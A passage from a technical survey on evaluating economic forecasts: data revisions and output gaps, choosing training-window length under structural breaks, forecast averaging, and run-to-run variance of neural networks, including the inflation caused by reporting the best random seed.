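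The output gap, the distance between actual GDP and its trend, is the other classic case. Central banks use it to judge whether the economy is overheating. Nobody observes the trend, so economists estimate it, and the estimate for the latest quarter changes as later quarters arrive. Orphanides and van Norden, in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time* (2002), applied several standard methods of estimating the trend to US data and compared real-time estimates, quasi-real-time estimates and estimates from the full final sample. The revisions to the gap were about as large as the gap itself. Revisions to published GDP explained only a minor part of this. Most came from the weakness of trend estimates at the end of any sample, so a quasi-real-time design, which cuts the sample at each date, already captures most of the problem.

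In a second paper (2005), Orphanides and van Norden tested whether the output gap helps to forecast US inflation. Many measures of the gap looked useful when they were computed from the final data. Forecasting models did much worse with the gaps a forecaster could have computed at the time, and often failed to improve on simple models that used past inflation and output growth.

The assessment of an output gap estimate, like the score of a forecast, depends on which vintage is treated as final. The Philadelphia Fed archives the Federal Reserve staff's gap estimates. In *The Federal Reserve’s output gap*, Quast and Wolters used those vintages to re-examine an earlier finding that the estimates had become reliable since the mid-1990s. They found a much smaller improvement when they compared the estimates with a later final vintage that included the revisions made after the financial crisis.

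When the predictors are ordinary monthly indicators, the loss of skill from using real-time data can be small or even negative. In Koenig and colleagues' study, the quasi-real-time version had a larger RMSE (1.86) than any of the real-time versions, partly because its forecasts were biased by 0.58 points. Revised data made their model look worse than it would have been in use. They conclude that a real-time evaluation is probably not worth the extra work if the forecaster plans to estimate on the newest vintage, because the quasi-real-time error was a fair guide to that method's real-time error (1.71).

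*Should forecasters use real-time data to evaluate leading indicator models for GDP* reaches a similar conclusion for Germany, using models that combine monthly and quarterly data. The choice between real-time and final data had little effect on the ranking of the indicator models. It did matter when the study combined business surveys with "hard" data such as industrial production and orders, because final data may understate the value of surveys. This is probably because agencies revise the hard data heavily and the surveys hardly at all, so using final data improves only the hard data.

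Revisions also affect the statistical tests that compare two models. The standard tests assume that the data used for estimation and scoring behave alike, which fails when a model is trained on revised figures and scored on first releases. Clark and McCracken, in *Tests of Equal Predictive Ability with Real-Time Data* (2009), derived versions of the tests that allow for revisions. Predictable revisions make the forecast errors correlate with the predictors, so the uncertainty in the estimated coefficients enters the test statistic. If revisions are news, meaning they were unpredictable, the usual tests remain valid. A researcher can first check this by regressing the revisions on what was known at the time, as Koenig and colleagues did.

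## Choosing the length of the training window

A short training window gives noisy estimates, while a long one can include data from before a structural break, a lasting change in the relationship that the model estimates. The best length depends on the date and size of the latest break, which forecasters rarely know precisely.

### One shift in the mean

The trade-off is easiest to derive for a series whose mean is constant except for one shift, from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_2$. The series varies around its mean with independent noise $u_t$ of standard deviation $\sigma$. The forecaster predicts the next value, $y_{T+1}$, with the average of the last $v = v_1 + v_2$ observations, of which $v_1$ come from before the shift and $v_2$ from after it.

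The next value is $\mu_2 + u_{T+1}$. The average over the window is $(v_1\mu_1 + v_2\mu_2)/v$ plus the average noise. Subtracting the average from the next value gives the forecast error:

$$e_{T+1} = u_{T+1} + \frac{v_1}{v}(\mu_2 - \mu_1) - \frac{1}{v}\sum_{t=T-v+1}^{T} u_t$$

The first term is next quarter's noise, which no forecaster can avoid. The middle term is the bias, the size of the shift multiplied by the share of the window that predates it. The last term is the estimation error, with variance $\sigma^2/v$. Let $\delta = (\mu_2 - \mu_1)/\sigma$ be the size of the break in standard deviations. The two noise terms are independent, so the expected squared error divided by the variance is

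$$\frac{E[e_{T+1}^2]}{\sigma^2} = 1 + \frac{1}{v} + \left(\frac{v_1}{v}\right)^2 \delta^2$$

Each older quarter lowers $1/v$ but raises the pre-break share $v_1/v$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best share:

$$\frac{v_1}{v} = \frac{1}{2 v_2 \delta^2}$$

If the right-hand side is 1 or more, the error falls with every quarter added and the longest window is best.

Suppose 200 quarters of data are available and the break happened 20 quarters ago, so $v_2 = 20$. The table gives the expected squared error, divided by the variance, for several window lengths.

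| Break size δ | Best window (quarters) | Error at best window | 20 quarters | 40 quarters | 80 quarters | 200 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1.005 | 1.050 | 1.025 | 1.013 | 1.005 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 1.013 | 1.050 | 1.028 | 1.018 | 1.013 |
| 0.2 | 53 | 1.034 | 1.050 | 1.035 | 1.035 | 1.037 |
| 0.3 | 28 | 1.043 | 1.050 | 1.048 | 1.063 | 1.078 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 1.048 | 1.050 | 1.088 | 1.153 | 1.208 |
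| 1 | 21 | 1.050 | 1.050 | 1.275 | 1.575 | 1.815 |

At $\delta = 0.3$ the best window is about 28 quarters, eight of them from before the break. Its error is 1.043, compared with 1.050 for post-break data only and 1.078 for all 200 quarters. At $\delta = 1$ using only the post-break data is practically the best choice, and the 200-quarter window has an error of 1.815. When $\delta$ is below about 0.16, the longest window is best, however far back the data go.

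At $\delta = 0.3$, the best window has an RMSE only 0.3 percent lower than the window of post-break data. At $\delta = 1$, the 200-quarter window has an RMSE 31 percent higher than the post-break window. Fine-tuning the length therefore improves forecasts little, while including many quarters from before a large break makes them much less accurate.

The size of a moderate break is hard to estimate from the data. If quarterly growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, $\delta = 0.3$ is a shift of 0.6 points in average growth. The standard error of an average over 20 quarters is 0.45 points, so a forecaster could easily see a shift of this size when there was none, or miss one that occurred.

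### Regressions and changes in volatility

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, derived the trade-off between bias and variance for regressions with any number of predictors, allowing both the coefficients and the noise variance to change at the break. They assumed strictly exogenous predictors, meaning predictors independent of past, present and future noise. In this setting, extending the window back past the break always increases the squared bias, but it can reduce the variance enough to improve the forecast. Pre-break data help most when the coefficients change little, when few observations have accumulated since the break, and when the noise was smaller before the break than after.

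If the predictors themselves behave alike before and after the break, the best pre-break share is

$$\frac{v_1}{v} = \frac{1 - \psi}{2\,(v_2 D - \psi)}, \qquad \psi = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2}{\sigma_2^2}$$

where $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the noise variances before and after the break. $D$ is the squared amount by which the break moves the forecast, relative to the uncertainty in estimating it. For a constant mean, $D$ is $\delta^2$, and with equal variances the formula reduces to the one above.

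In the earlier case of $\delta = 0.3$ and 20 post-break quarters, the best window grows from 28 to 30 quarters if the pre-break variance was half the later one ($\psi = -0.5$). If the pre-break variance was twice the later one ($\psi = 1$), the best window contains only post-break data. US output growth was much more volatile before the mid-1980s than in the two decades that followed, so a forecaster working around 1990 had more reason to drop old data than if only average growth had shifted. If only the variance changed, and it rose, the full sample is best for estimating the coefficients, but the forecaster should still use the post-break variance to judge the uncertainty around the forecast.

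$D$ depends on the values of the predictors at the forecast origin. If one coefficient rose and another fell, the two changes can cancel out at one origin and add up at another, so the best window can differ between adjacent quarters even without a new break. After several breaks, old data become steadily less useful if the coefficients moved in the same direction each time, but they can be more useful than recent data if the coefficients have returned to earlier values.

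### Autoregressions

The predictors in an autoregression are past values of the series itself, so they are not strictly exogenous. As a result, least squares underestimates persistence in small samples. Pesaran and Timmermann (2003) measured this bias in *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, using 50,000 simulated series per case. When the true slope of a first-order autoregression is 0.9 and there is no break, the average estimate is 0.70 with 20 observations and 0.86 with 100.

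The estimate from post-break data alone is also biased, and pre-break data can offset that bias. Suppose the slope fell from 0.9 to 0.6 at the break. The small post-break sample biases the estimate downward, and pre-break data raise it. With 20 post-break observations, the bias is −0.125 without pre-break data and −0.003 with five pre-break observations. Adding pre-break data can reduce both the bias and the variance. For a forecast made when the series is above its mean, the RMSE falls from 1.066 without pre-break data to 1.037 with 50 pre-break observations. The RMSE would be 1 if the coefficients were known exactly.

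If the slope instead rose from 0.3 to 0.9, both effects lower the estimate. With 20 post-break observations, adding five pre-break ones reduces the RMSE only from 1.070 to 1.065, and adding 100 raises it to 1.216.

In the same simulations, long windows did best when the mean of the series shifted from 1 to 2 and the slope was 0.9. With 20 post-break observations, adding 100 pre-break observations lowered the RMSE from 1.078 to 1.014. The paper concludes that an expanding window is difficult to beat for breaks of this size. The break is smaller than it looks, however, because the intercept equals the mean multiplied by one minus the slope. It therefore moves only from 0.1 to 0.2, a change of a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. The longest window also did best at $\delta = 0.1$ in the constant-mean case.

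Nocciola (2019), in *Finite sample forecast properties and window length under breaks in cointegrated systems*, found similar patterns for groups of series that wander individually but keep a stable long-run relationship, and showed that the forecast error can rise before it falls as the window grows. In one simulation with 10 post-break observations, the error was largest when the window also included five pre-break observations. With 20 pre-break observations, it fell below the error from using post-break data alone, and it was smallest at the longest window. A forecaster who tried only slightly longer windows in that case would wrongly conclude that including pre-break data increases the error.

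### Estimating the break

In practice, methods for choosing the window may require the forecaster to estimate the date of the break, its size, or neither. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) compared several of these methods. The simplest is the post-break window, in which the forecaster estimates the model only on observations after the latest break. Bai and Perron's procedure estimates the number and dates of breaks in a regression, and the forecaster uses it to find the latest one. This method ignores the benefit of including some pre-break data, but it requires an estimate of only the break date.

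In the trade-off method, the forecaster estimates the break date, then the coefficients and noise variances on either side of it. The forecaster puts these estimates into the formula for the expected error and includes the share of pre-break data that minimizes it. This window is theoretically the best if the estimates are right. But pre-break data are most valuable when there are few observations since the break, which is also when the estimates of the post-break coefficients are poor.

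An earlier paper, *Model Instability and Choice of Observation Window*, uses reversed Cusum procedures to look for breaks. A Cusum test adds up a model's successive forecast errors and signals a break when the total drifts too far from zero. The reversed version starts at the latest observation and works backwards. The paper found that choosing the window this way could improve forecasts of US stock returns.

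### Cross-validation

Cross-validation does not need a break date. At each forecast origin the forecaster runs a small pseudo-out-of-sample evaluation on past data:

1. Reserve the most recent observations for validation. Pesaran and Timmermann reserved 25 percent of the sample.
2. Set a minimum window length. They used 10 percent of the sample and recommend at least two to three observations per estimated parameter.
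3. For each possible starting date, forecast every reserved observation from a window that begins at that date and ends just before the observation.
4. Choose the starting date with the lowest mean squared error.
5. Estimate the model from that date to the forecast origin and make the forecast.

The search at each origin uses only earlier data, so it causes no look-ahead leakage. A long validation period favours windows that worked years ago, while a short one makes the ranking of windows noisy.

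A fourth option is to make one forecast from each admissible starting date of the training window and average them, either with equal weights or with weights based on the inverse of their validation errors.

Pesaran and Timmermann tested the methods on 5,000 simulated series per case, in which the variable to be forecast depends on its own previous value and on one predictor. The next table gives the mean squared error for samples of 100 observations, divided by that of a model estimated on all 100. The square roots of these ratios are relative RMSEs. The cross-validation and averaging results are for an unknown break date.

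| What changes | Post-break window | Trade-off method | Cross-validation | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.017 | 1.017 | 1.032 | 1.030 |
| Predictor's coefficient from 1 to 1.5 after observation 50 | 0.862 | 0.868 | 0.833 | 0.825 |
| Predictor's coefficient from 1 to 2 after observation 50 | 0.487 | 0.498 | 0.493 | 0.546 |
| Predictor's coefficient from 1 to 1.5 after observation 75 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.828 | 0.791 |
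| Predictor's coefficient from 1 to 2 after observation 75 | 0.400 | 0.429 | 0.559 | 0.563 |
| Noise standard deviation from 1 to 4 after observation 75 | 1.207 | 1.191 | 1.030 | 1.038 |

Averaging is best when the break is small, because the break test then estimates its date poorly. For the smaller change after observation 75, knowing the true date would lower the post-break window's ratio from 0.863 to 0.750. When the break is large, the test estimates its date well, and the post-break window is best or nearly best. The trade-off method is slightly worse than the post-break window when coefficients change, because it relies on more estimated quantities. When only the noise changes, the full sample is best.

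Cross-validation did badly after the large late break partly because every candidate window contained at least 10 pre-break observations. It reserved 25 observations for validation and required a window of at least 10, so no window could start later than observation 65. A forecaster who suspects a recent break can shorten the validation period, but this makes the ranking of the windows noisier.

### Averaging and down-weighting

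*Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows* (Pesaran and Pick, 2010) explains why averaging forecasts from windows of different lengths works. Every window that includes data from before the break gives a biased forecast, but a shorter window has a smaller share of that data and therefore a smaller bias, so the average bias is smaller than that of the longest window. The average forecast usually has a larger variance than the longest window's forecast, because the shorter windows use fewer observations. The reduction in bias outweighs this except for the smallest breaks.

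For a constant mean with a single shift of $\delta$ noise standard deviations, the expected squared errors can be calculated exactly. With 100 observations, 20 of them after the break, the average of the forecasts from all windows of at least 10 observations has an expected squared error of 1.017 times the noise variance if there is no break, compared with 1.010 for the full sample. The average has the lower error at $\delta = 0.4$ (1.061 against 1.112) and at $\delta = 1$ (1.297 against 1.650). In simulations, its error was also 0.11 to 0.16 lower than that of a post-break window with an estimated break date for $\delta$ up to 0.75, but higher at $\delta = 1$.

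Clark and McCracken proposed a simpler version in 2009 that averages one rolling and one expanding forecast. It adds almost no work, because an evaluation that compares the two schemes already produces both forecasts.

Exponential down-weighting keeps all the data but gives each observation slightly less weight than the next one. For a constant mean, the forecast is

$$\hat y_{T+1} = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\gamma^{T-j}\,y_j$$

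where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, an observation loses half its weight in about 14 quarters, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ in about 69. The estimation error does not vanish in a long sample. It settles at $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$ times the noise variance, which for $\gamma = 0.95$ is the estimation error of a 39-quarter window. The forecaster has to choose $\gamma$, and the best value depends on the size and date of the break, as the best window length does. In Pesaran and Pick's calculations, $\gamma$ affected the results more than any setting of the averaging method did.

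The next table compares the methods by applying the constant-mean calculation to 200 quarters of data with a break 20 quarters ago.

| Method | No break | δ = 0.3 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 20 quarters (post-break data) | 1.050 | 1.050 | 1.050 |
| Last 40 quarters | 1.025 | 1.048 | 1.275 |
| All 200 quarters | 1.005 | 1.078 | 1.815 |
| Average of the 40- and 200-quarter forecasts | 1.010 | 1.054 | 1.500 |
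| Average over every window from 20 to 200 quarters | 1.008 | 1.058 | 1.560 |
| Exponential weights, γ = 0.95 | 1.026 | 1.037 | 1.154 |
| Exponential weights, γ = 0.99 | 1.007 | 1.063 | 1.630 |
| Best mix of the 20- and 200-quarter forecasts, if the break is known | 1.005 | 1.033 | 1.048 |

At $\delta = 0.3$, exponential weights with $\gamma = 0.95$ give a lower error than the best single window (1.043). A single window gives each old observation either full weight or none, and a method that reduces the weights gradually can do better. The averages protect against a moderate break with little loss of accuracy, but at $\delta = 1$ they are still much less accurate than using only post-break data. Equal-weight averaging over every length has an error of 1.560 at that break size because most of the windows between 20 and 200 quarters are long.

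The gains can be much smaller on real data. Pesaran and Pick forecast weekly returns on 20 equity index futures, with data ending in November 2008. Averaging over ten windows gave an RMSE 3.2 percent lower than a post-break window with estimated break dates, and the difference was statistically significant in 40 to 45 percent of the series. An expanding window gave an RMSE 3.0 percent lower than the post-break window, so almost all of the gain came from not relying on estimated breaks. Weekly returns are nearly unpredictable, which limits how much any method can improve the forecasts.

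### Coefficients that drift

All the calculations above assume sudden breaks. Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, assume instead that the coefficients change smoothly over time. Under that assumption, the best rolling window grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, where $T$ is the number of observations. A sample eight times as long therefore calls for a window four times as long. The constant of proportionality is unknown, so they estimate the best window from the data:

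1. Test whether the coefficients are constant, using Bai and Perron's test. If the test does not reject constancy, use the full sample.
2. Otherwise, choose a pilot window by Pesaran and Timmermann's cross-validation.
3. On the pilot window, fit a regression in which each coefficient follows a straight line through time, and read off its value at the forecast origin.
4. Among rolling windows between about $1.5\,T^{2/3}$ and $4\,T^{2/3}$ observations, choose the one that minimizes $\left((\hat\beta_R - \tilde\beta)'x_T\right)^2$. Here $\hat\beta_R$ holds the rolling estimates, $\tilde\beta$ the values from step 3 and $x_T$ the latest predictors.

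With 200 quarters, the limits in step 4 are about 51 and 137 quarters. Step 4 minimizes the squared difference between two forecasts, so it selects the rolling window whose forecast is closest to that of the straight-line regression. In simulations, using the regression's forecast directly worked well one period ahead but tended to do poorly two periods ahead, while the rolling forecasts were usually as good or better.

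The method allows lagged values of the forecast variable as predictors and horizons beyond one quarter, but not unit roots, which make a series wander without returning to a mean. The formula behind Pesaran and Timmermann's trade-off method requires strictly exogenous predictors. Inoue and colleagues say this of Pesaran and Timmermann's methods in general, but Pesaran and Timmermann explicitly recommend cross-validation and averaging for autoregressions and other dynamic models.

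Inoue and colleagues tested the method on US output growth and inflation, using data from 1960 onward to forecast 1984Q1 to 2014Q3. The benchmark was the same model with a fixed 40-quarter window. For output growth one quarter ahead, the chosen windows often reduced the RMSE, by 1.3 to 7.7 percent. For inflation, they hardly helped at short horizons, consistent with the finding that the coefficients of the inflation models were mostly stable. The method did worse during the recession of 2007 to 2009, which Inoue and colleagues attribute to an outlier.

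The results for output may partly reflect longer windows rather than better-timed ones. If the researchers applied the limits in step 4 to the data available at each origin, the shortest allowed window passed 40 quarters in 1994, and from then on the method always used more data than the benchmark. A comparison with a fixed window of 80 quarters, or with an expanding one, would distinguish between the two explanations.

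### Testing whether a break matters for forecasting

Standard break tests detect whether the coefficients changed at all, but a forecaster needs to know whether they changed enough to make forecasts from the post-break window more accurate than forecasts from the full sample. Boot and Pick (2017) built a test for this in *A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting*.

In the constant-mean case with a known break date, the two windows are equally accurate when

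$$T\,\tau(1-\tau)\,\delta^2 = 1$$

where $\tau$ is the fraction of the sample that lies before the break. With 200 quarters and a break 20 quarters ago, this gives $\delta = 0.24$. When the forecaster has to estimate the date, the post-break window becomes less accurate and the break has to be larger to justify using it. The square root of the left-hand side then has to reach as much as 3 instead of 1. For a break 30 quarters into a 200-quarter sample, that raises the threshold for $\delta$ from about 0.2 to about 0.6.

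The test measures the gap between the forecasts from the two sets of coefficients at each possible break date, relative to the gap's uncertainty, and takes the largest value across dates. It weights the coefficients by the latest predictors, so coefficient changes that cancel out in the forecast do not affect the result. The critical values are high because the null hypothesis allows for a harmless break. At the 5 percent level they run from 23.7 for an early break to 11.4 for a late one, compared with 8.85 in Andrews' standard test.

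Boot and Pick applied both tests to 130 monthly US series, using autoregressions estimated on moving windows of 120 months and looking for breaks in the intercept. With one lag, Andrews' test found a break in 21.9 percent of the windows and the new test in 10.2 percent. With six lags, the shares were 11.4 and 3.7 percent. They used each test to choose between the post-break window and the full 120 months. Where at least one test found a break, forecasts based on the new test had a mean squared error 5 percent lower than those based on Andrews' test with one lag, and 7 percent lower with six lags. The gains were largest for interest rates and exchange rates. Much of the improvement may come from using the post-break window less often, since the comparison is with a forecaster who uses it whenever Andrews' test detects a break.

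The forecaster can also combine the two forecasts. The best weight on the full-sample forecast is $1/(1+\zeta)$, where $\zeta$ is the left-hand side of the equation above. The forecaster can estimate $\zeta$ from the data. The row for a known break in the table of methods uses this weight. In Boot and Pick's simulations, the combined forecast was more accurate than the post-break forecast for almost all break sizes and dates, but the full-sample forecast was more accurate than either for small breaks.

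### Models with many parameters

Every extra coefficient adds estimation error, so flexible models need longer windows. Pesaran and Timmermann's formula for regressions with stable noise implies that, for a model with $p$ coefficients, the expected squared error is roughly

$$1 + \frac{p}{v} + \left(\frac{v_1}{v}\right)^2 d^2$$

where $d$ is the number of standard deviations by which the break moves the forecast. The estimation term is $p$ times as large as for a constant mean, while the bias term is unchanged. The best pre-break share becomes $p/(2v_2d^2)$, and the longest window wins whenever $d$ is below $\sqrt{p/(2v_2)}$.

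With 20 post-break quarters, that threshold is 0.16 for one coefficient, 0.5 for 10 and 0.71 for 20. If the break is $d = 0.3$, estimating a constant mean from only the 20 post-break quarters gives a smaller error than using 200 quarters (1.050 against 1.078). For a model with 10 coefficients, the shorter window gives a larger error (1.50 against 1.12), so a break of this size doesn't justify discarding the old data.

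The approximation $p/v$ understates estimation error in short windows. If the predictors are normally distributed with mean zero, the exact term is $p/(v-p-1)$. With 10 coefficients and 20 quarters, the exact term is 1.11, while the approximation gives 0.5. For the GDP model of Koenig and colleagues, even the approximate term was 0.4 at the first forecast origin.

For neural networks and penalised regressions, the number of parameters overstates the estimation error, because the penalty reduces that error while adding some bias. A strongly penalised network with hundreds of weights can behave like a regression with a handful of coefficients. The best penalty depends on the length of the window, so a researcher who tunes the penalty on 160 quarters and then trains the network on 40 will usually have too weak a penalty, and the short window will look worse than it needs to. Tuning the penalty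 and the window together at each forecast origin avoids this. Network forecasts also vary with the random starting weights, which the formula does not account for, and averaging several runs reduces this variance.

A single window length also suits a large model less well than a small one. Some coefficients may be stable for decades while others drift, and a window short enough for the drifting ones discards older data that would help estimate the rest. Inoue and colleagues expect their method to perform worse for this reason when a model has many predictors.

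## Averaging models that give a different forecast on every run

Training a neural network twice with identical data and settings usually gives two different forecasts, whereas a least squares regression gives the same forecast each time it is estimated on the same training window. The spread between training runs can be larger than the reported gain in accuracy.

### Why runs differ

Training a neural network starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the errors on the training data. The squared error of a least squares regression has a single lowest point, but a network's error has many low points, and the one that training reaches depends on the starting weights. Two networks with different final weights can fit the past equally well and still give different forecasts for next quarter. Paranhos (2021), in *Predicting Inflation with Neural Networks*, explains the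 sensitivity of her US inflation forecasts this way.

The order of the data also matters, because most training programs process the observations in random order, in small batches, and adjust the weights slightly after each batch. Dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting, adds more randomness by switching off some of the network's units at each step. *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts* (2020) trained one network 50 times with different starting weights and batches. Some runs had small errors six hours ahead, the lead time used in training, but forecast very poorly further ahead.

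An echo state network's forecasts vary between runs because the researcher draws most of the weights at random and estimates only the final linear equation. Language models that sample their answers also vary. Many Bayesian models have no formula for the forecast, so the software approximates it by averaging thousands of random draws. The forecasts from different runs get closer as the number of draws grows, because every long simulation approaches the same answer. Training a network for longer does not make two runs converge like this.

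Computers generate random numbers from a starting number called the seed, so a researcher can repeat a run by fixing the seed. *TinyCast* (2026), a study of a small forecasting model, notes that the repeat may not be exact, because parallel processors can add numbers in a different order and change the last digits. Even with a fixed seed, the chosen run can be an unusually good or bad one.

### Why averaging helps

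Suppose a researcher trains a network $K$ times. Let $f_k$ be the forecast of run $k$ for one quarter, $\bar f$ the average of the $K$ forecasts and $y$ the outcome. The error of each run splits into two parts:

$$f_k - y = (f_k - \bar f) + (\bar f - y)$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the runs gives two squared terms and a cross term. The cross term is $2(\bar f - y)$ times the average of $f_k - \bar f$, which is zero because deviations from an average sum to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

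$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(f_k - y)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(f_k - \bar f)^2$$

The squared error of the averaged forecast equals the average squared error of the runs minus the variance of their forecasts. For example, if two runs forecast growth of 1.0 and 3.0 percent and actual growth is 2.5 percent, their squared errors are 2.25 and 0.25, which average 1.25. The variance of the two forecasts is 1.00. The averaged forecast is 2.0 percent, and its squared error is 0.25, which equals 1.25 − 1.00.

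The average does not always beat the best run. In the example, the run that forecast 3.0 has the same squared error as the average, 0.25. Had growth been 3.0, that run would have been exactly right and the average would have missed by a full point. But the forecaster does not know in advance which run will be best, and the squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the average of the runs' squared errors. The identity holds in every quarter, so it also holds for the mean squared error over the evaluation sample. It applies to forecasts from windows of different lengths too.

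Averaging cannot remove an error that all the runs share. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) simulates economies of interacting firms and households, with 12 runs each for Austria and Germany. The German runs forecast growth of about 5.1 percent on average, while actual growth was 3.86 percent. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.8 points, so the standard error of the 12-run average is only about 0.2 points, and more runs would not close the 1.2-point gap.

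Only the forecasts should be averaged, not the networks' internal weights. Two networks can give the same forecasts with their units in a different order, so averaging their weights is meaningless. To interpret a network's internal signals, Paranhos had to pick a single run.

### Three different RMSEs

A study with many runs can report the mean RMSE over the runs, the RMSE of the averaged forecast or the RMSE of the best run. The mean RMSE estimates the accuracy a forecaster can expect from training the model once. The RMSE of the averaged forecast measures a procedure that trains the model many times, and it can never exceed the mean RMSE. The RMSE of the best run applies only to a forecaster who knew in advance which run would be most accurate.

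Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, report ten runs that forecast the next day's closing level of the S&P 500. The mean RMSE of the runs was 53.97 index points, the RMSE of the averaged forecast was 53.71 and that of the best run was 53.24. The standard deviation of the RMSE between runs was only 0.37, but by the identity above, a typical run's forecast lay about 5 points from the average forecast. Runs with similar RMSEs can therefore give quite different forecasts. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) also reports that accuracy over many series hardly depended on the seed, while forecasts of single series did.

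Paranhos trained each of her networks 1,400 times and reported the RMSE of the averaged forecast. She also tested each run against that average at a horizon of 24 months. For the network with the most parameters, most runs did about as well as the average and a few did better. For every other type of network, most runs were significantly less accurate than the average and none was significantly more accurate.

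### Fen and Undavia's pooled forecasts

Fen and Undavia (2022), in *Improving Macroeconomic Model Validity and Forecasting Performance with Pooled Country Data*, were early to report the spread between runs in a study of GDP. They wanted to forecast US GDP growth with a recurrent network, which reads the quarters in sequence. Their network has about 17,000 parameters, and US data offer only about 300 quarters. They therefore added data from 49 other countries. The inputs were past GDP growth, consumption growth and unemployment, and the test set was 2008Q4 to 2020Q1, or 46 quarters. (Some of their tables start in 2009Q1, which is probably a slip.)

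The next table shows the RMSE in percentage points of growth. The best economic model is the most accurate at each horizon among an autoregression, a vector autoregression, a factor model and a structural model of the economy. The last row is for the median forecast from the Philadelphia Fed's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF).

| Forecaster | 1 quarter ahead | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
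| Network, US data only | 3.46 | 3.37 | 3.01 | 3.23 | 3.30 |
| Network, pooled data | 2.35 | 2.52 | 2.50 | 2.62 | 2.60 |
| Best economic model | 2.24 | 2.48 | 2.50 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| SPF median | 1.86 | 2.11 | 2.36 | 2.46 | 2.65 |

Pooling clearly helped the network, but it never beat the best economic model by more than 0.03 points. To check that the result did not depend on luck, Fen and Undavia trained the network 100 times for each horizon. The mean RMSE over the runs was between 2.4 and 2.6, with a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.06. A single training run could easily have made the network look better or worse than the best economic model, depending on the seed.

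They also looked at the run that did best on the validation data, the 20 quarters from 2003Q4 to 2008Q3. On the test set this run was often less accurate than the average run, probably because 20 quarters are too few to distinguish a good run from a lucky one. They recommend using the mean or median forecast of many runs instead.

Fen and Undavia re-estimated the economic models on an expanding window but trained the network only once, on data from before the validation period. Its forecasts for 2019 came from weights fitted to data that ended in 2003. They expected re-estimation to improve the network, so the comparison probably understates its accuracy. Re-estimating it at each of 46 origins, with 100 runs each time, would have required 4,600 models per horizon instead of 100.

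Their second reason was that re-estimating on the data available at each date would have required old data vintages for all the countries, and many of those vintages are hard or impossible to find. They therefore scored all the models and the SPF on 2020 data, although the survey's forecasters had worked with the figures of their time. But they could have re-estimated the models in a quasi-real-time evaluation on the 2020 data, which would have needed no old vintages, only extra computing.

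Fen and Undavia also tested the models on 2009Q4 to 2019Q4, a period with no recession. The network's averaged forecast had an RMSE of 1.7 at every horizon and no longer beat the best economic models. An autoregression on the pooled data had an RMSE of 1.6 at short horizons and 1.5 at long ones. Fen and Undavia conclude that the network's advantage came mainly from recessions.

The runs also differed more on this test set, with standard deviations from 0.08 to 0.21. Two quarters ahead, the run that did best on the validation data had an RMSE of 2.3, compared with 1.8 for the average run. The validation data now extended to 2009Q3 and included the whole recession, so picking the best run on it favoured runs that handled a deep slump, while the test period was ten years of steady growth.

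### What picking a lucky run adds

If Fen and Undavia had reported the run with the lowest RMSE on the test set, the network's lead over the best economic model five quarters ahead would have grown from 0.03 to about 0.18 points. This estimate assumes that the RMSEs of the runs are normally distributed, in which case the best of 100 runs is on average 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.06, that is 0.15 points, or 6 percent of an RMSE of 2.5.

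The table gives the expected gain for other numbers of runs. The third column uses the standard deviation on the main test set, 2.4 percent of the RMSE. The last column uses the standard deviation for forecasts two quarters ahead on the test set without a recession, 10 percent.

| Runs | Best run, in standard deviations below the mean | Apparent gain, main test set | Apparent gain, no recession |
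|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 3% | 12% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4% | 15% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 5% | 20% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 8% | 32% |

On the test set without a recession, the best of 100 runs would have had an RMSE of about 1.35 two quarters ahead and would have appeared to beat the SPF's 1.5. The true gain from picking the best run may be smaller, because training tends to produce a few very bad runs but no equally good ones, which inflates the standard deviation.

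*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) calls this practice seed hacking. It amounts to tuning the seed on the test period. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, found that choosing the best seed on classification tasks inflated the score in 92 percent of data sets. The inflation vanished once a data set had about 5,000 observations, far more than any quarterly evaluation has. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) found risky uses of seeds in more than half of 85 papers on language processing.

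Choosing runs by their past errors causes no leakage, but the evidence on whether it helps is mixed. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2025), in *From Many Models, One*, drew 1,000 versions of each of four echo state networks and forecast US GDP growth over 48 quarters. For their most accurate design, the simple average of the 1,000 versions had an RMSE 0.85 times that of a forecast of average past growth. Always using the version with the smallest total squared error so far lowered this ratio to 0.77, and it beat the simple average in all four designs. This rule updates its choice every quarter, whereas Fen and Undavia chose once, before the test began. The rule also needs each version to stay the same long enough to build up a record, so it can't be used if the researcher retrains the network from new random weights at each origin.

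The same study shows that a single published run can mislead. An earlier study, which introduced reservoir computing networks for mixed-frequency data, had reported one random draw of each of four designs. That draw was more accurate than the average of 1,000 versions in two designs and less accurate in the other two. For the most accurate design, the single draw had a relative RMSE of 0.83, slightly better than the average.

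### How many runs are enough

Let $M$ be the mean squared error of an average over infinitely many runs and $V$ the variance between runs. If the runs are independent, the expected mean squared error of an average over $K$ runs is

$$M + \frac{V}{K}$$

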